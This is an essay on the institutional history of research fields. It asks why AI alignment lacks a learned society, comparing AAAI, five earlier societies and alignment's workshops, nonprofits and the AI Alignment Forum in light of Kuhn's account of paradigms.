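# Professional associations for AI safety and the missing learned society for alignment

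## What a learned society does and what its existence shows about a field

Most established research fields have a learned society, a body of individual members that works to advance a field of knowledge. It usually holds meetings, publishes a journal, awards prizes and elects its officers. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, appears to have no such society, although companies run alignment teams, foundations fund the work and the literature is large. The closest equivalent is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit membership body that dates from November 2024, but its name suggests a much broader scope than alignment.

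### Alignment, safety and ethics

Whether alignment lacks a learned society depends partly on how broadly the field is defined. A typical alignment question is how the people who trained a model could tell whether it pursues the goal they intended or another that happened to earn the same reward during training.

AI safety is the study of preventing harm from AI systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of control. It is wider than alignment because a model can follow its user's intentions perfectly and still enable harm. For example, a safety researcher might measure how much a model would help an amateur break into a hospital's network.

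AI ethics is the study of the moral and social questions that AI raises, such as fairness, accountability, privacy and power. For example, ethicists ask what a bank owes people whom a model turned down for a loan, and who is responsible if the model was wrong. The field overlaps with alignment research. Ethicists and alignment researchers both claim the question of whose intentions a system should follow when its users disagree.

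### Five kinds of body

The American Association of Immunologists is a learned society in the ordinary sense. In March 2026 it announced the officers and committee leaders its voting members had chosen for terms beginning on 1 July (AAI, 2026).

A professional association represents people in an occupation, and may set entry requirements, a code of conduct and sanctions. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, for example, has a code of ethics. Under its fellowship rules (AIAA, 2026), members must comply with that code and be up to date with dues to be in good standing. It also elects fellows, as a learned society would, so the two types overlap. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main society for AI researchers, describes itself as a scientific society, but on its membership page it invites readers to consider it their professional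 society.

A trade body's members are organisations. For example, individual researchers cannot join the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. A campaign group exists to change policy or public opinion, and it need not give its supporters a say in how it runs. Bart Selman, a past president of AAAI, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, but signing gave nobody a vote in the institute.

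A conference series can bring a field together every year without having members. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society is an example. Programme co-chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, ethics and philosophy convene it each year (AAAI, 2025). Its two sponsors, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the older society for computing as a whole, provide the standing organisation.

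### Seven functions

A body's name is a poor guide to which of these it is, so it helps to look at what it does. Seven functions cover most of what learned societies provide, and each is easily confused with something similar.

| Function | What counts as having it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Individuals can join on published terms, and joining gives them rights | A mailing list, a donor roll, or membership for organisations only |
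| Elected government | Members choose most of the governing body, for fixed terms | A board that appoints its own successors |
| Regular meeting | The body itself holds a meeting for the field on a known cycle | A single workshop, or a slot at another body's conference |
| Reviewed publication | The body controls a journal or proceedings, and researchers review what goes in | A newsletter or blog |
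| Recognition of work | Researchers honour their peers for contributions already made | Grants, which pay for work still to come |
| Rules of conduct | A written code binds members, with someone to hear complaints and a sanction | A statement of values with no procedure behind it |
| Collective voice | The body has a procedure for taking positions in its own name | A letter whose signatories speak for themselves |

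A learned society differs from a well-run nonprofit mainly in that its members elect its leaders. A nonprofit with money and good staff can provide nearly everything else on the list.

### The checklist applied to AAAI

AAAI was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Anyone interested in AI research and development can join. Membership costs $135 a year, or $50 for full-time students and $20 for regular members in selected developing countries. The *Bylaws of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* give each regular member one vote and student members every right except the vote.

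AAAI's members elect twelve councilors, four each year for three-year terms. They also elect a President-Elect, who serves two years in that post, then two as President and two as Past-President. Six committee chairs sit on the Executive Council without a vote. The Secretary-Treasurer, whom the President picks with the council's approval, is normally the only voting member of the council not elected by the membership. In line with these rules, AAAI currently lists twelve councilors, four with terms ending in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029.

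Members elect the society's leaders, but a Nominating Committee keeps tight control over nominations. The committee consists of the Past-President and the councilors whose terms are about to end, and it may nominate a single candidate for President-Elect. Members can add a candidate for the council through a petition signed by 500 members or by members holding 5% of the voting power, but the petition clause does not cover the presidency.

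AAAI holds its annual meeting of members during its annual conference, whose fortieth edition was in Singapore in January 2026. At the opening ceremony, AAAI (2026) reported 30,948 submissions, about twice the previous year's 15,532, and an acceptance rate of roughly 17.5% in the main track. Review had two phases. In the first, each paper got at least two human reviews and a clearly labelled review from a language model, which gave no score or recommendation. Papers that advanced to the second phase got at least three human reviews. The association publishes the accepted papers through its own imprint, AAAI Press, in volumes such as AAAI's *Vol. 40 No. 47* (2026). It also publishes the quarterly *AI Magazine*, but AAAI earns the mark for reviewed publication through its proceedings, because conference proceedings in computer science have much of the standing that journals have in other fields.

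The society honors its members in many ways. Each February members nominate candidates for Fellow, usually people with at least ten years of sustained contributions, and a committee of nine Fellows considers the nominations. The society also gives awards for dissertations, service and papers with lasting influence. In 2026 the Classic Paper Award went to two papers from the 2011 conference, one on representing the contents of knowledge bases as learned vectors and one on getting robots to follow commands in everyday language.

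AAAI's Executive Council adopted a code of professional ethics on 28 January 2019, adapting it from ACM's. Much of it is general (avoid harm, be honest, respect privacy), but some clauses bear directly on AI safety. Under the code, members should take extraordinary care to identify risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess it often as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. Members also have an obligation to report signs of risk, and whistleblowing may be necessary when leaders fail to act. A subcommittee of the Executive Council reviews complaints under a separate *Code of Conduct for Conferences and Events* (2019).

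AAAI can expel a member who breaches either code. The bylaws require written notice with reasons, a hearing, and the votes of two-thirds of the whole council. Expulsion ends only the person's membership. AAAI does not license AI researchers, so an expelled member can go on doing the same job. A medical regulator has much more control over doctors' conduct because it can bar them from practising. By comparison, AAAI is far from being a professional association in the full sense.

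Collective voice is the hardest of the seven functions to credit to AAAI. As a US charity, it may not make lobbying a substantial part of its activities or intervene in election campaigns. It speaks mostly through panels that its presidents convene. One studied the long-term effects of AI in 2008 and 2009. Another produced a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), that panel had 24 experienced researchers, led by Francesca Rossi, then the outgoing president, and covered 17 topics. To get the whole community's opinion, the panel ran a survey, which drew 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). By comparison, roughly 26,000 people served on the programme committee for the 2026 conference. AAAI still published the report as its own.

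Nineteen past, serving and incoming AAAI presidents signed a letter on the risks and benefits of AI, urging AAAI and its members to expand their work on safety and ethics. According to a note at the end, the views are those of the signatories and not necessarily of their institutions, so the letter does not meet the test in the table, although it reads like a statement by the association. The panel report meets the test, if somewhat weakly.

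So AAAI performs all seven functions. Its mission includes safe and responsible AI, and it gave alignment a special track in 2026. That makes it at least a possible society for alignment researchers, although it covers the whole of AI.

### Kuhn's claim about paradigms and societies

AAAI's record shows that AI researchers have organised themselves, but not whether a field that does so must also agree on how to do research. The best-known claim connecting organisation with agreement comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" for a scientific achievement that gives a research community its problems, methods and standards. It must be striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve.

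His worked example is electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of it as important experimenters. One group took attraction and friction as fundamental and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Another thought attraction and repulsion equally basic. Others treated electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, and several of them tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar (an early device for storing charge) in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's theory explained the jar, which did the most to win over the other electricians, even though the theory never quite accounted for why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. After that, they could stop arguing about foundations and build special equipment for narrower questions. The French experimenter Nollet held out, and by Franklin's account lived to be the last of his sect, apart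 from one pupil.

Kuhn writes that specialist journals, specialists' societies and the claim to a place in the curriculum have "usually been associated with a group's first reception of a single paradigm".

Kuhn hedges this claim more than people who borrow it tend to notice. He says "usually", and he exempts medicine, technology and law because those fields exist mainly to meet an external social need. He also limits the claim to the period from the early nineteenth century, when specialisation took its institutional form, to shortly before he wrote, when the trappings of a specialty had gained a prestige of their own. The exemption and the time limit both matter for alignment. A field whose purpose is to stop AI systems from acting against people's intentions looks at least partly like medicine. Any society for it would also come decades after the period Kuhn described, when researchers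 might found one simply because respectable fields have them.

Even within those limits, "associated with" leaves open what causes what. On one reading, a society is a sign of agreement that already exists, because the paradigm comes first and makes the society's ordinary work possible. Referees can judge a paper when they share a standard for good work, and a prize committee needs some common idea of an achievement. Kuhn's text tends to support this reading, since he says that receiving a paradigm sometimes turns a group into a profession or a discipline. In later work he described specialties that split off from a parent field, or grow up where two fields overlap, and only gradually acquire a journal and a society. On that account, a specialty may lack a society simply because it is new.

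The other reading is that a learned society helps produce agreement. Researchers who had worked separately start to review each other's papers and debate in person, and students copy the work that wins prizes. Some bodies pursue agreement openly. One goal of the Computing Community Consortium is to "build consensus around research visions", according to its *Posts Tagged ‘AI’* page. Stating this goal isn't evidence that the method works, and the consortium's job of steering research and funding is narrower than a learned society's.

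AAAI fits neither reading neatly. The outstanding papers at its 2026 conference included one on description logic, a formal language for representing knowledge, and one on a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. The two papers come from traditions with different methods and different ideas of what counts as a result. AAAI has met for more than forty years without merging these traditions, and it evidently hasn't needed to. A defender of Kuhn could answer that AI is a group of specialties, each with its own paradigm, and that AAAI covers them all. That may well be right, but then a society's existence shows only that people share a subject, which alignment researchers already do.

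The two readings imply different times for a society to appear. If societies are a sign of agreement, they should appear after a field has accepted some central achievement. Alignment's lack of a society would then suggest that its researchers have no such achievement yet, and founding a society now would not give them a paradigm. If societies help to produce agreement, some should appear while rival schools are still quarrelling, and the lack of one may be part of the reason alignment researchers remain divided.

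## How five other fields founded their societies, 1930 to the 1990s

The dates when other fields founded their societies can help show whether societies follow agreement or help to produce it. Five fields are especially useful because their founders faced obstacles that might also explain why alignment has no society. Econometricians relied on one rich patron and had no settled methods. Risk analysts came from many disciplines and had to deal with values as well as facts. Cryptologists worked on a subject that an intelligence agency wanted to keep secret. Conservation biologists were in a hurry and openly committed to a cause. The field of AI and law was very small.

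These five societies aren't a random sample, and all of them survived. Their histories can therefore show that founders sometimes overcome an obstacle, but not how often the same obstacle stops a society from forming.

### The Econometric Society, 1930

In the 1920s, economists who used mathematics found it hard to publish. In September 1926 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote to a French colleague, François Divisia, to suggest a new organisation with its own journal, as Bjerkholt recounts in *Ragnar Frisch and Econometrica*. Frisch complained in the letter that the general economics journals took mathematical papers only occasionally, and then expected the author to avoid mathematical language as far as possible. The same year he introduced the word "econometrics" for a discipline that would test the abstract laws of economics against numbers.

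The Yale economist Irving Fisher had tried to start a society for mathematical economics in 1912, but too few people were interested. The details are missing, but Bjerkholt (2014), in *Econometric Society 1930*, considers the core of the story true.

In June 1930 Fisher, Frisch and Charles Roos, a mathematical economist, tried again. They wrote to 28 scholars, most of them well established, to ask whether an international association could help turn economics into "a genuine and recognized science". Most of those who replied liked the idea, but John Maynard Keynes didn't. He thought multiplying associations was an evil unless they had a clear purpose, and he couldn't see what this one would do unless it published a journal.

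The replies differed most on who should belong. The three organisers had proposed to admit only people who knew economic theory and mathematics, had some knowledge of accounting and had published original work. Harald Westergaard, a Danish statistician, pointed out that David Ricardo, a great economic theorist, was no mathematician. John Maurice Clark of Columbia University was reluctant to help mathematical economists take over the whole of economic theory. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist then at Bonn, told the organisers to choose clearly between a society strictly for mathematical economists and one for all theorists of standing. He thought both policies defensible, but warned that if they started with a few eminent non-mathematicians, they would have to admit others to avoid giving offence, and most members would probably end up with little connection to the society's aims.

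Divisia worried that a journal called *Economic Science* would look like an attempt to monopolise economics, and that other economists would take the association for "a machine of war". He preferred Frisch's invented word because it described a particular tendency in economics and left others free to work differently.

The Econometric Society's organisers gained wider support without giving up control. Their draft constitution, which Bjerkholt thinks Schumpeter influenced, had two classes of member. Regular members needed no publications but had very little say in running the society. The Fellows held power, and they had to have published original contributions to economic theory, or statistical, mathematical or accounting work that bore on it. Even regular members had to be elected by a postal vote of the whole membership, and for the first few years a single vote against could keep a newcomer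 out. By the standard of a modern learned society, its government was only partly elected.

On 29 November 1930 the organisers invited 83 people to a meeting in Cleveland, Ohio, a month later, when economists, statisticians and mathematicians would be there for their annual meetings. More than half of those invited lived outside the United States. Sixteen people came, ten of whom had been invited. Bjerkholt thinks the other six, including the mathematician Norbert Wiener, probably came from a joint session in the same hotel that afternoon. The group spent about two hours on the constitution, voted to found the society and elected a council of ten. They made Fisher president, although he wasn't there.

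The founders agreed that the society should unite economic theory with measurement, but they disagreed about what that involved. Some of the people in Cleveland took "quantitative" to mean simply "statistical", until Schumpeter gave a long speech on why the society's work had to rest on theory. The Americans then dropped Wesley Mitchell, perhaps the most respected economist in the country, as their candidate for the council, which Frisch considered particularly important. The leaders largely agreed on who their great predecessors were, but they looked to different ones as models of good work. Frisch's hero was Knut Wicksell, Schumpeter's was Léon Walras and Fisher's was Augustin Cournot.

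The new society had no money for a journal. Frisch already knew that the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for economic research in many countries, didn't support journals. By the end of 1931 the society had 163 charter members, or 173 by Bjerkholt's later count. They paid $2 each in the United States and $1 elsewhere, for a total of less than $350. Roos and Fisher considered asking a thousand American millionaires for $500 each, hoping that one in two hundred would agree.

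Alfred Cowles, an American businessman who had heard about the society, wrote to Fisher in August 1931 and offered to finance a journal. That October he promised in writing to cover any deficit, including the costs of editing and printing. Fisher told Frisch that an "angel" had fallen from the sky. The Europeans on the council were warier of a businessman they didn't know. Divisia feared that the society could lose control of the journal and that Cowles would have a monopoly on publishing econometric work. The council accepted the offer in early 1932, but the European reaction persuaded Cowles not to call his own research body the Econometric Foundation.

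The first issue of *Econometrica* came out in January 1933, two years after the Cleveland meeting. Cowles had committed to paying for three years but continued for much longer. He doesn't seem to have had much influence on what the journal printed, although Divisia had feared that the patron would have a monopoly. Cowles disliked the spelling "Oekonometrika" and helped talk Frisch out of it, and Frisch couldn't persuade him to fund payments to authors. But Frisch had much more power as editor, and at first he judged most papers himself instead of sending them to outside referees.

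For about ten years Frisch received too little of what he called "real econometric work", and some issues were thinner than he had planned. He commissioned surveys of economic theory and statistical technique, along with articles on the field's great predecessors. When he couldn't get enough surveys, he sometimes relabelled ordinary submissions as surveys.

Econometricians also had no agreed view of probability. Applied economists in the early twentieth century believed that the economy obeyed real and constant laws, and used statistics to measure the constants. They might estimate that a 10% rise in the price of wheat cuts sales by 4%. To judge whether the true figure could easily be 3%, they would have needed probability theory, but they thought it didn't apply to economic data. Morgan, in *Haavelmo's probability model* (1990), calls this a contradiction, because statistical inference rests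 on probability theory. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo tried to supply that foundation in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), which the society published as a supplement to *Econometrica*.

Hoover notes in *Haavelmo's Reception* (2012) that some econometricians credit Haavelmo with founding econometrics as a separate discipline. If they are right, the Econometric Society is about fourteen years older than its discipline. Hoover calls the importance of Haavelmo's programme "unsettled business" among econometricians, so they may never have fully agreed on a common approach. The society gave Haavelmo a place to publish and readers who cared about the problem. It's hard to know whether econometricians would have taken up his ideas as quickly without the society.

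### The Society for Risk Analysis, 1980

Risk analysts founded their society to support a journal, whereas the Econometric Society existed for two years before it had one. By early 1979 Robert Cumming, a scientist in the biology division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had decided that people who studied risk or dealt with it in their work needed somewhere to publish. According to the Society for Risk Analysis (2020), he contacted colleagues in the United States, Europe and elsewhere and found that they agreed. Robert Tardiff, then at the National Academy of Sciences, helped him assemble a steering group, which first met at the academy in Washington.

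The society was officially incorporated on 28 August 1980, and the first issue of *Risk Analysis* appeared in March 1981 (Thompson, Deisler and Schwing, *Interdisciplinary Vision*, 2005). By then, Cumming had been working on the idea for about two years.

Risk analysts had no single method of their own. Estimating the danger from a store of nuclear waste, for example, means working out how the containers corrode, how groundwater moves and what a given dose of radiation does to people. This takes engineers, geologists and biologists, who each have their own idea of a good study. *Risk Analysis and Society* cites a history of the field by Rechard (1999), who drew partly on Cumming's writing and concluded that risk assessment isn't a distinct branch of study. The society's founder seems never to have expected risk analysts to become a single discipline in the ordinary sense.

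Risk analysts also had to deal with values. A toxicologist can estimate how many extra cancers a chemical in drinking water will cause, but the estimate doesn't show how many are acceptable, or whether it matters that most of them would occur in one poor town. Risk analysts can disagree about these questions and still use each other's estimates. The Society for Risk Analysis lists aims that include spreading knowledge of risk and risk methods, encouraging people to apply the methods, and helping members develop their careers. Members can support these aims without agreeing on how much risk is too much.

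The society has held annual meetings and published its journal continuously since 1981. A learned society can evidently mix disciplines and values, at least when people from the different disciplines want to read the same journal. Cumming intended the society for practitioners as well as researchers, so it could recruit people who assessed risks for a living, whatever their training.

### The International Association for Cryptologic Research, 1982

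Cryptologists, who design and break codes, had a more powerful opponent, the US government. It had a near-monopoly on the subject within the country until the mid-1970s, mainly through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) writes in *Stanford* magazine that their principles now form the basis of all modern cryptography. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but regarded their technique as classified anyway.

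In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the professional body that had published Hellman's papers, warning that the institute and its authors might be breaking laws on arms exports and secrecy. Reporters at *Science* then discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. Schwartz thought it was legal and told Hellman that Stanford would defend him if the government prosecuted him, but couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him.

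Hellman was due to present work with two graduate students, Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle, at a symposium at Cornell University that October. Schwartz advised against letting the students speak, because Stanford would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. The students still wanted to speak, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the symposium took place without incident.

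The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt better codes and it would no longer be able to read their messages. Hellman conceded that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful to the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that businesses and private citizens now needed protection too, because so much of their information was on computers. Bobby Ray Inman, who became the agency's director that summer, went to California to hear the researchers out. He found that they were working on the security of commercial computers, a problem his agency hadn't yet noticed.

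Inman still wanted to limit publication. He sought a law restricting research on codes, but Congress was not interested. He then organised a voluntary system in which the agency reviewed papers before publication. It lasted about ten years and broke down as people found more and more uses for cryptography.

The NSA had more success with technical standards. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks came to use widely. The agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key had only 1/256 as many to try as with a 64-bit key.

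The agency could also influence the field through research grants. It advised the National Science Foundation on applications and let through one from Ronald Rivest because the wording was too general to alarm anyone. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, a cipher that now protects most encrypted internet traffic. In 1979 the agency offered to fund his co-inventor, Leonard Adleman, in place of the foundation. Adleman feared his work would be classified and protested until the foundation gave him a grant.

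A few years later, cryptologists founded their society. David Chaum organised the Crypto '82 conference in Santa Barbara and proposed an international association in his opening remarks. According to *Accounts of IACR Formation*, a collection of reports from the time, the attendees nominated a planning committee of seven, which first met at the end of the conference. Four of the seven, including Diffie, worked for companies. A fifth, Ernest Brickell, worked at Sandia National Laboratories, part of the US government's nuclear weapons complex. Chaum was the only member at a university. Researchers who worked for companies and the government could therefore found a society, even in a field as sensitive as cryptology.

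The popular account *David Chaum* presents the founding of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) as an act of defiance. In that version, more than fifty cryptographers attended the first Crypto conference in 1981, the NSA afterwards warned scientific organisations against hosting such talks, and Chaum recruited people for 1982 by letter or in person because he was wary of using the phone.

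The reports from 1982 and 1983 give coordination as the reason for founding the society. David Kahn, a writer on codes who sat on the planning committee, reported that there had been many conferences in a short time and that several people wanted some coordination. The NSA also took part in the first conference. The conference programme, which CWI's *Big Brother in a Quantum World* reproduces, lists an NSA speaker on a panel about national and commercial security, with Diffie as moderator. Secrecy was an obstacle for the field, but the evidence that it drove Chaum to found the society is weak.

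IACR held conferences before it started a journal. A research centre in Udine, Italy, co-sponsored its European conference in March 1983, and the *Journal of Cryptology* first appeared in 1988. In the first issue, Brickell (1988, *Editorial*) explained that nobody had needed such a journal before the mid-1970s because there was so little public research. Researchers had since produced a great deal, but it was scattered across conference proceedings and journals meant mainly for other readers.

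Eleven years after Meyer's letter, cryptologists were openly testing a government standard in their own journal. The first research paper in IACR's new *Journal of Cryptology*, according to its contents list, was by Kaliski, Rivest and Sherman, who investigated whether the Data Encryption Standard formed what mathematicians call a group. If it did, encrypting a message twice with two different keys would be the same as encrypting it once with some third key, and the second encryption would add no security.

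Cryptographers also had a shared achievement before they had a society, which is the order Kuhn described. Diffie and Hellman's paper came out in 1976, six years before Crypto '82, and RSA followed in 1977. Having this work first probably also helped them against the NSA. By the time the agency tried to restrict publication, the central ideas were already public, and the researchers had Stanford's lawyer and much of the press on their side.

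### The Society for Conservation Biology, 1985

Conservation biologists had no comparable breakthrough, and Michael Soulé, who led the founding of their society, didn't think they could wait for one. Soulé (1985) thought conservation biology was to the rest of biology what surgery is to physiology. He called it "often a crisis discipline", in which people have to act before they know all the facts. A conservation biologist may, for example, have to advise on a reserve's boundaries before anyone knows how much land its animals need. Soulé accepted that this made the field a mixture of science and art that required intuition as well as information.

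Organising the field still took several years. Soulé and Bruce Wilcox organised its first international conference in San Diego in 1978. Between then and 1985, according to the encyclopedia entry *Society for Conservation Biology*, conservation biologists moved from studying the same problem in separate disciplines towards a joint approach.

The society dates from the second conference, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where two temporary committees, chaired by Jared Diamond and Peter Brussard, discussed whether the field needed a society and a journal. Soulé recalls in the Society for Conservation Biology's *History of the Society* that after the chairs reported back, at about five in the afternoon on 8 May 1985, the attendees approved an informal motion by acclamation and asked him to take it from there. The ecologist Stuart Pimm, who was present, gives Soulé most of the credit in *The Soul(é) of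 Conservation*, but the piece is an affectionate tribute.

The new board of governors met in Washington in March 1986, according to SourceWatch's *Society for Conservation Biology*. The first issue of *Conservation Biology*, edited by David Ehrenfeld, came out in May 1987, two years after the vote in Ann Arbor. The econometricians had taken about as long to publish their journal.

The founders were united more by a purpose than by a method. They wanted to stop species from dying out, and a geneticist and an expert on land use could both help with that without agreeing on what a good study looked like. This gave the society a reason to exist before its members had settled their scientific differences. It also left open how far a scientific body should go in arguing for what its members want.

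That question caused serious trouble in 2012, when the society had a dispute over advocacy in its journal and the editor left. The society's president from 2011 to 2013 defended advocacy on the website of the Endangered Species Coalition, a campaign group. He wrote that large majorities of members had consistently supported it over the society's 25-year history, and that scientists don't gain credibility by quietly publishing facts without advocating for anything. He considered wanting to help solve a hard problem a form of advocacy, and nothing to be ashamed of. He also argued that US law requires the government to plan for endangered species to recover, so scientists who contribute to these plans are just helping it obey the law.

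This is one side's case, and its strongest point is about what members want. But a majority of members can't settle what belongs in a research paper. Referees can check an estimate of how fast a frog population is shrinking, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that the government ought to buy the frogs' marsh. If both claims appear in the same paper, readers who oppose the purchase may also doubt the estimate. A society can avoid some of these problems by taking positions in its own name and keeping them out of its journal, but it still has to decide which sentences in a paper count as advocacy.

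Urgency and a common cause helped conservation biologists organise quickly. Twenty-seven years after they founded their society, a dispute about that cause led to the departure of their journal's editor.

### The International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, 1990s

Researchers in AI and law study, among other things, how a program could represent legal rules or reason from earlier cases. Few people know enough about both subjects to do this well. In the 1990s, these researchers set up their own association instead of relying on the much larger societies for AI researchers and lawyers.

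The International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL) says that membership is free and open to anyone interested in the subject. People join by emailing their name, location, organisation and address, and then receive messages from its mailing list. The association runs conferences, has an academic journal, and supports PhD students with workshops and awards.

IAAIL has a regular meeting and a journal, two of the seven functions on the checklist, and its awards provide at least some recognition of work. Whether it offers real membership is less certain. IAAIL describes the benefits of joining as access to a community, research and news, and its membership page doesn't mention a vote, which suggests that members get little more than mailing-list subscribers do. The page doesn't list the number of members either, so the association's small size is an inference from its narrow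 subject.

Even so, small numbers alone don't look like much of a barrier. Sixteen people founded the Econometric Society, and it had fewer than 200 members a year later. A field can be too small, as Fisher found in 1912, but a society that charges nothing and has few duties can survive with a modest membership. Expensive functions, such as a large independent conference or a paid staff, are harder to sustain with so few people.

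### Whether agreement came before the society

The five cases differ most in how much their founders had agreed on when they started.

| Society | Obstacle | First journal issue | Agreement at the founding | Did a common method come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econometric Society, 1930 | Unsettled methods and one patron | January 1933 | An aim: to unite theory with measurement | No. Haavelmo's probability approach came in 1944 |
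| Society for Risk Analysis, 1980 | Mixed disciplines and values | March 1981 | A subject, and the need for a journal | No. Methods came from several disciplines |
| International Association for Cryptologic Research, 1982 | Secrecy | 1988 | Central ideas, published in 1976 | Yes |
| Society for Conservation Biology, 1985 | Urgency and a cause | May 1987 | A purpose: to prevent extinctions | No. Soulé thought that members had to act without one |
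| International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, 1990s | Small size | Has a journal | A subject | Unclear |

Only the cryptologists clearly had a shared achievement, in Kuhn's sense, before they founded their society. The econometricians, risk analysts and conservation biologists had agreed on a subject or a purpose, a much weaker kind of agreement that a new field can reach early.

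Given the limits Kuhn put on his claim, only the Econometric Society clearly counts against it, and he allowed for exceptions. There is also little evidence that societies produce agreement. The best example is Haavelmo's essay, which appeared in the Econometric Society's journal, but econometricians were still arguing about it almost seventy years later. Risk analysts have met every year since 1981 and still draw their methods from several disciplines.

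## Alignment research organises through forums and nonprofits, 2000 to 2022

Early alignment researchers shared a subject and a purpose, which had been enough for the conservation biologists to start a society. The alignment researchers instead set up small nonprofits and a website, which gradually came to do much of a society's work.

### Workshops and retreats

The oldest of the nonprofits began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its Singularity Summit drew prominent thinkers and the general public every year from 2006 to 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, also started LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality that became a centre for debate about AI risk. In December 2012 the institute sold the summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name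 to avoid confusion. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wrote on its blog that the design of its new website reflected a recent shift away from "movement-building".

A month before the sale, four people had spent a week at the institute's first research workshop. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists about 25 more between April 2013 and July 2018. Most had eight to thirteen participants and lasted from a weekend to a week. One in April 2013 lasted three weeks and led to a paper on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The paper showed how programs that can read each other's source code could cooperate by proving facts about each other.

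The workshops also helped MIRI find staff. Nate Soares attended in December 2013 as a Google employee, and by May 2015 he worked for MIRI. Patrick LaVictoire made the same move from a software company. MIRI also paid the expenses of local groups through a programme called MIRIx, openly aiming to find people to invite to its main workshops or hire. It listed groups in fifteen places, from Oxford to Kagoshima, and told organisers that a meeting could be as simple as reading MIRI papers with friends and going out to dinner.

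In 2016 MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a larger event, a 22-day colloquium. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, with about 15 there on an average day. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that some of the researchers had never interacted before or had only talked remotely.

The Future of Life Institute had more success in reaching well-known AI researchers. The eleven-person organising committee for its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico included three founders of DeepMind and the two chairs of AAAI's earlier panel on the long-term effects of AI. Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, also took part in the conference. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the sessions covered jobs, the prospects for human-level AI, a possible "intelligence explosion" and the law. The organisers kept the media out and promised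 not to share anyone's statements without permission.

The institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. Beforehand, the organisers collected existing views on how to manage AI, condensed them into a list of principles and surveyed the attendees about it. Small groups revised the list at the conference, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and then everyone voted on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). One principle was that designers should ensure highly autonomous systems have goals that align with human values.

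Even people who signed the list had reservations about it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the limits of future AI. But the principle seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he considered a distraction from more pressing problems such as job losses.

Neither conference became an annual meeting for the field. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, came closer with its workshop. The second was in April 2018 (Rice, *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*). The sixth, in June 2022, had nearly 145 attendees and offered three days of talks and panels, with beach walks and bonfires to bring the AI safety community together (CHAI, 2022). For the tenth, CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*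 (2026) puts the number of invited researchers, practitioners and policymakers at about 250. The workshop was by invitation, whereas members of a learned society can normally register for its meeting.

### The AI Alignment Forum

From about 2015, some researchers who had met at workshops continued their discussions on the Agent Foundations Forum. The site was for one approach to alignment, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. The LessWrong team wanted to include people with other approaches, so it opened a test version of the AI Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

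The founders wrote at the launch that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal, but they now thought a website would work better. Several companies and institutes had blogs about alignment, but the founders thought none suited discussion among the 50 to 100 people working in the field. On a forum, authors could publish immediately and get answers the same day, and anyone could link to their posts. Readers could also rate each post, which the founders considered a faster and more comprehensive form of peer review.

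The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of 2021 repeats most of these reasons and describes alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it still lacked a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. The founders hoped that better discussion would help the field develop good standards and methods. They were betting that an institution, in this case a website, could help produce agreement.

Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, also called attracting newcomers a core goal of the forum's design and promised better introductory material. Researchers from different schools of thought wrote series of posts for the launch. One covered "embedded agency", the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and another covered how a machine could learn what people value.

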